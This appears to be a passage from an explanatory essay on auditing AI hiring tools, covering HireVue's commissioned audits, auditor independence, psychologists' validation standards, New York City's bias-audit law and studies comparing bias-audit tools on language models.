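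The report is strongest where I-O psychology has the longest experience. Its most surprising gap is that it doesn't discuss the models' features, even though critics had attacked HireVue for analyzing applicants' faces. By October 2020, HireVue had stopped building facial features into new models, but it was removing them from older ones only at each model's annual review. Some models in use that month may therefore still have scored faces, and the report doesn't discuss whether they should.

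### What the parallel audit added

The bias audit by ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's firm, partly filled the gap on applicants. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Besides HireVue's staff, the auditors interviewed a client, an AI fairness researcher, and organizations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They asked each how the product could fail and how that would affect them. They learned that some candidates didn't understand what the assessment was looking for, and that people who couldn't or didn't want to take it might come disproportionately from certain groups.

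HireVue's software set aside about 5% of recordings for human review because the answers were too short to score, and work prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed by ethnicity. Minority candidates more often gave answers such as "I don't know." HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the algorithm score such recordings. This closed the gap in human review rates, but ORCAA doesn't say in its report whether the candidates affected got better or worse results.

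ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." It had accepted HireVue's word that the company had made the promised fixes. As with Landers's audit, the publicity claimed more than the report did. In a January press release, HireVue (2021) called the audited case "representative," but ORCAA had written that the case was not necessarily common or representative of the company's business. Brookings said HireVue had misrepresented the audit.

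Together, the two audits cover more of the twelve components than either does alone. They still leave out cultural context, consent and predictive bias, and neither auditor surveyed a sample of ordinary applicants.

### Consultant or auditor?

HireVue chose and hired Landers for the audit, and their relationship continued afterward. In September 2021, five months after releasing the report, HireVue (2021) announced a research fellowship for Landers that would produce at least two scientific papers and help the company develop product features. HireVue's chief executive called it a "logical extension" of earlier work. In *Landers Receives Artificial Intelligence in Assessment Research Fellowship*, a notice from Landers's university department, Pollack (2021) wrote that the research would focus on games and also explore the interview platform, both of which Landers had just audited.

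Neither announcement suggests that HireVue offered the fellowship while the audit was under way. Research on the games was also a sensible response to their weaknesses. But auditors who know that a satisfied client may later support their research have a reason to please the client, even if they never act on it. Brookings recommends that companies pay for an audit before they see the results and that the auditor have no other financial relationship with them. It argues that if vendors choose their auditors, the auditing firms that stay in business will be the ones vendors like to hire.

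Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, a nonprofit that offers a course for AI auditors, objected to the whole practice. Carrier told HR Brew that reports like those from HireVue and pymetrics are "a consulting gig" rather than audits. In Carrier's view, a real audit needs independent standards, certified practitioners and no feedback loop to the company. Landers used independent standards, but the profession had no certificate for AI auditors, and there was a feedback loop. HireVue commented on the draft, and the report includes advice on how the company can improve its products and defend them in court. Carrier's description therefore fits Landers's audit, though Carrier also has an interest here, since ForHumanity trains auditors.

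This objection reflects a worry about what the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls audit-washing, in which a company claims credit for an audit without doing the work. Landers's report gives some protection against that because it lists the hours and documents, discloses Landers's other ties to industry, and identifies what HireVue withheld, such as the names of the psychologists who had reviewed two of its main studies. It also discloses that one game had not been validated against existing measures and that others had no reliability data. Costanza-Chock and colleagues want the law to require auditors to disclose key findings, and by that standard the report did better than many private audits.

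Disclosure doesn't make an auditor independent, though. An auditor whom the vendor selects, pays and later supports as a researcher only loosely fits Landers and Behrend's call for an independent external auditor. The report is best read as an expert review commissioned by the vendor. Its criticisms deserve more trust than its praise, because criticism is harder to write for a paying client.

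## How psychologists, AI auditors and lawmakers have received the approach

Industrial-organizational psychologists have been the most receptive audience for *Auditing the AI auditors*, as expected, since the article builds on their own standards. In January 2023 their professional body, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, released guidance on validating and using AI-based hiring assessments. The guidance cites the article on the need to agree on what fairness means. But Landers was on the task force that wrote the guidance, so the citation is weak evidence that the article had persuaded anyone new.

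### What the psychologists' society asks for

The society had published five demands a year earlier, and the guidance explains them in more detail. *Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins* presented them to the EEOC on the society's behalf. The society wants an assessment's content and scoring to relate clearly to the job. It wants scores to be fair and unbiased, consistent if someone retakes the assessment, and accurate in predicting job performance or another relevant outcome. It also wants developers to document every step and decision so that others can verify and audit their work. All five demands fit the components of Landers and Behrend's framework that cover the model and the research behind it. None directly concerns consent or what applicants understand.

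The demand for fairness is the contentious one. Testing professionals reject defining fairness as equal outcomes, meaning equal pass rates or average scores across groups. Tippins told the commission that unequal outcomes should prompt an investigation but don't prove that a test is unfair. The society looks instead for equitable testing conditions, an equal chance to show the skills the job needs, and freedom from measurement and predictive bias. For example, a video interview that scores facial features could deny a disabled applicant that equal chance unless the employer can show that those features matter for the job.

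Some developers of hiring software have made similar outcomes across groups a goal. Pymetrics promised to satisfy the four-fifths rule, and HireVue's software reduces group differences while it builds a model. Tippins warned that such routines may be inappropriate if they adjust scores according to group membership.

Much of this dispute is about how much accuracy models lose when gaps between groups are closed, the diversity–validity dilemma that HireVue's psychologists faced. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes a study by Kassir and colleagues that suggests the dilemma is less rigid than psychologists have thought. The study covered about 400,000 candidates and 60 models built for 26 employers, and found weighted impact ratios of 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white ones and 0.98 for women compared with men. But the researchers were affiliated with the platform they studied, and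 high impact ratios alone can't show that the models chose good workers.

Vendors have another reason to aim for equal outcomes. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers generally have to validate a test only if it has adverse impact, so a vendor that equalizes selection rates may never have to show that its product works. Tippins argued that employers need evidence of validity either way, because without it they can't know whether an assessment is accurate or compare it with alternatives.

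Tippins also acknowledged that some AI tools fit the profession's methods badly. Experts can check each question in an ordinary test for wording that disadvantages a group, but they can't easily do this for an algorithm with hundreds or thousands of variables. Researchers had done little work on checking complex algorithms for predictive bias, and courts had barely considered the methods. If a vendor updates its algorithm whenever new data arrives, two applicants for the same job may get scores from different versions.

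Tippins also warned about models that only sort applicants by how much they resemble a group of "good" employees, saying that nobody should read such a score as a prediction of job performance without further evidence. Pymetrics trained its models to make much the same comparison, and its auditors didn't check for that evidence.

### Two other emphases in AI auditing

Scholars of AI auditing also cite Landers and Behrend, though not always for the twelve components. The article has been cited, for example, for the general worry that people mean different things by "auditing." Two other proposals published in 2022 emphasize other things.

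Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, ask whether the traits that hiring tools claim to measure are sound. One of their examples is software that judges a candidate's trustworthiness from a video interview. An auditor might confirm that it gives men and women similar scores, but that would mean little if nobody can read trustworthiness from a face. They propose that auditors fill in a matrix with seven entries: the tool's name, the stage of hiring where employers use it, its goal, its data, how it works, the assumption behind it, and the intellectual history of that assumption.

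Sloane and colleagues don't cite Landers and Behrend, but the two approaches overlap considerably. Under Landers and Behrend's framework, an auditor of the trustworthiness software would ask what in the job analysis justified using it and which study showed that it worked. Sloane and colleagues also want psychologists among the auditors, along with social scientists and historians of science.

Landers and Behrend take their standards from a century of psychological testing, while Sloane and colleagues think auditors should question parts of that tradition. Sloane and colleagues trace the idea behind pymetrics's games, that ability is innate and tests can reveal it, to eugenics. They also point to growing disagreement among psychologists about whether personality stays stable over a lifetime. The tradition's assumptions are worth questioning because auditors trained in it may not notice them,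 though a game may still predict performance even if the idea behind it has ugly origins.

Sloane and colleagues also raise a practical problem that is not listed among the twelve headings. Employers often use several tools in a row, and each can pass its bias on to the next. A résumé scorer might treat men and women equally, but few women would reach it if the software that invited people to apply had mostly contacted men. An auditor who looked only at the scorer could miss the main cause of an unequal result.

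Costanza-Chock and colleagues are more concerned with who takes part in an audit. They surveyed 152 people in and around AI auditing, interviewed ten, and recommended that auditors directly involve the people whom a system is most likely to harm. Of the 46 who answered a question about such involvement, 19 called it critical, but only two supplied documents showing that they had done it. Landers and Behrend's framework partly addresses this through components on what applicants understand and on respect for persons, but an auditor could examine both without giving applicants any say in what the audit looks for. ORCAA came closer to direct involvement in its HireVue audit, for which it consulted groups representing candidates.

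Costanza-Chock and colleagues also recommend a formal system for evaluating auditors and "potentially" accrediting them, though their respondents ranked accreditation among the three lowest of 13 options for regulation. Landers and Behrend's framework doesn't cover accreditation. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want governments to mandate audits by professional auditors who follow established standards. The framework's components could supply part of those standards, but not a licensing scheme.

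A better list of things to examine cannot make a company act on the findings. In the survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company never made. Respondents split almost evenly over whether regulation should define what an audit involves. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm had audited HireVue for bias, worried that legal definitions would be "too narrow."

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 gives O'Neil's worry some support. The city passed it in late 2021, before Landers and Behrend's article appeared, and it took effect in July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor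 counts the people in each group who scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to act on a bad result.

These requirements cover only part of one component, the model's outputs. The notice and the published summary also give applicants and outsiders some information. But the auditor doesn't have to examine reliability, validity, predictive bias, the criterion or the job itself, so the hypothetical Tool A, which picks applicants at random, would probably do very well in the audit.

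Counting people above the median can also hide a large gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 0.92, and the published audit would show only this figure. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.06 ÷ 0.14 = 0.43.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They searched for hundreds of hours because they knew of no public register. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

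Some audit results had little connection to the tool being audited. The law allows made-up "test data" if there isn't enough data from real applicants, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone in the unknown group belonged to one demographic group:

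lowest possible selection rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest possible selection rate = (known selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

For example, suppose an employer selects half the applicants from group X and 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to group Y, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 20 applicants didn't give their race. If all 20 belonged to group Y and the employer rejected them, group Y's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 120 = 0.375 and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If the employer selected all 20 instead, the ratio would be 1.08.

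Where auditors disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

Auditors didn't calculate impact ratios consistently. By definition, no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

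Readers also struggled to tell which employer's hiring an audit described. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Auditors may legally pool data from several employers, so this doesn't necessarily break the law. But an applicant to JetBlue can learn little from such a report about how JetBlue uses the software.

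*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, drew on interviews with auditors and others who knew the law. Groves concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of audits that made hiring fairer. Auditors had trouble getting data. One interviewee blamed lobbying by large employment companies for narrowing the law, which covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially" assists human judgment. The law did give auditors a standard test, and they reported that it also led some companies to adopt wider responsible-AI practices.

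The city could standardize the impact ratio test because an auditor needs only a table of applicants to compute the ratio. Audits covering all twelve components would reveal much more, but a law requiring them would be far harder to enforce because auditors would have to judge such things as whether a job analysis is thorough or a criterion is fair.

The European Union's AI Act also classifies hiring systems as high-risk and will require their developers to assess them for bias. Those duties now start in December 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well they work.

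### Ten audit tools and ten models

Even a much better law would depend on auditors having methods that give consistent answers. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias-audit tools on the same ten general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose developers have since released stronger models. All ten tools tested for gender bias about occupations. One had the models write descriptions of people, another tested which person they matched a pronoun to, and another had them choose between equally qualified job candidates. Together, the tools used 268 test items covering 40 occupations.

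Eight of the ten tools measured bias clearly different from zero. The questions in the other two, BBQ and BiasAsker, are so direct about stereotypes that the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

The eight tools did not agree on which models were worse. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means every tool ranks the models in the same order and 0 means there is no overall agreement. Random rankings averaged 0.12, and the tools would have needed a score above 0.23 to show agreement beyond chance. The comparison covered nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between job candidates based on their names, which was arguably the right response but left the model without a score.

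Guey and colleagues then estimated each tool's reliability with a standard method familiar to psychologists. They split the tool's items in half and checked whether both halves ranked the models alike. Only two tools reached even moderate reliability, at .57 and .56, and several were near or below zero. The models might have been too similar to rank, so the researchers added six older or smaller ones. Several tools became more reliable, with one rising from .39 to .71, but the tools still didn't agree with one another.

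The most likely explanation is that the tools measure different things. Models tended to follow male stereotypes when they wrote freely about people, but they tended to favor women when they had to pick a candidate. A similar pattern appeared with social class, where models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions. An auditor who reports only that a model "is biased" therefore leaves out the direction of the bias and the kind of task that produced it. For a hiring tool, testing how a model chooses candidates is probably more relevant than testing how it writes about them.

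Guey and colleagues don't cite Landers and Behrend, but they apply the same reasoning to the audit that Landers and Behrend apply to the model. They treat the audit as a measuring instrument, and ask whether it gives consistent results and what it measures. They also use an old formula from psychological testing to estimate how much longer an audit would have to be:

times longer = target reliability × (1 − current reliability) ÷ (current reliability × (1 − target reliability))

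The tool that had models describe people had 40 items and a reliability of .392. To reach .80, it would need about 248 items, or 6.2 times as many (0.8 × 0.608 ÷ (0.392 × 0.2) = 6.2). Another tool would need about 1,000 items instead of 32. These estimates are rough because the reliability figures are very uncertain.

The study has other limits. The researchers rebuilt the tools rather than running the original code, and two of the tools were their own. With only nine models, they could rule out strong agreement between the tools but not weak agreement. They also tested general-purpose models, not finished hiring products. Still, an employer who chooses between two similar vendors using one bias score has little reason to trust the choice.

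### Competence as well as bias

None of those ten tools checks whether a model is good at choosing employees. *Fairness Is Not Enough*, by the independent researcher Kevin Webster, tests eight widely used AI platforms for both this ability and bias. In the first experiment, Webster gave them matched fictitious résumés to see whether signs of race or gender changed the ratings. Bias appeared, but it varied with the job and the combination of race and gender. In the second, Webster submitted résumés that didn't fit the job and others with manipulated keywords. Several platforms that had seemed relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant from irrelevant experience.

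Webster proposes that auditors always test for both bias and competence, which is close to Landers and Behrend's position and draws partly on the same ideas about reliability and validity. The paper also distinguishes between stability in candidates' rank order and stability in their actual scores. A tool might give everyone five points more on Tuesday than on Monday and leave the order of candidates unchanged. This would affect an employer who interviews everybody above 60, but not one who interviews the top ten.

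Webster's results support the case for examining more than selection rates, but they don't test the framework. No published study seems to have examined whether auditors who use the twelve components reach better or more consistent verdicts than those who don't. Researchers could test this by planting known flaws in a hiring tool and having several teams audit it, only some of them using the framework. Auditors might struggle to agree, since those in New York differed over how to calculate a simple ratio, and most of the twelve components require far more judgment.
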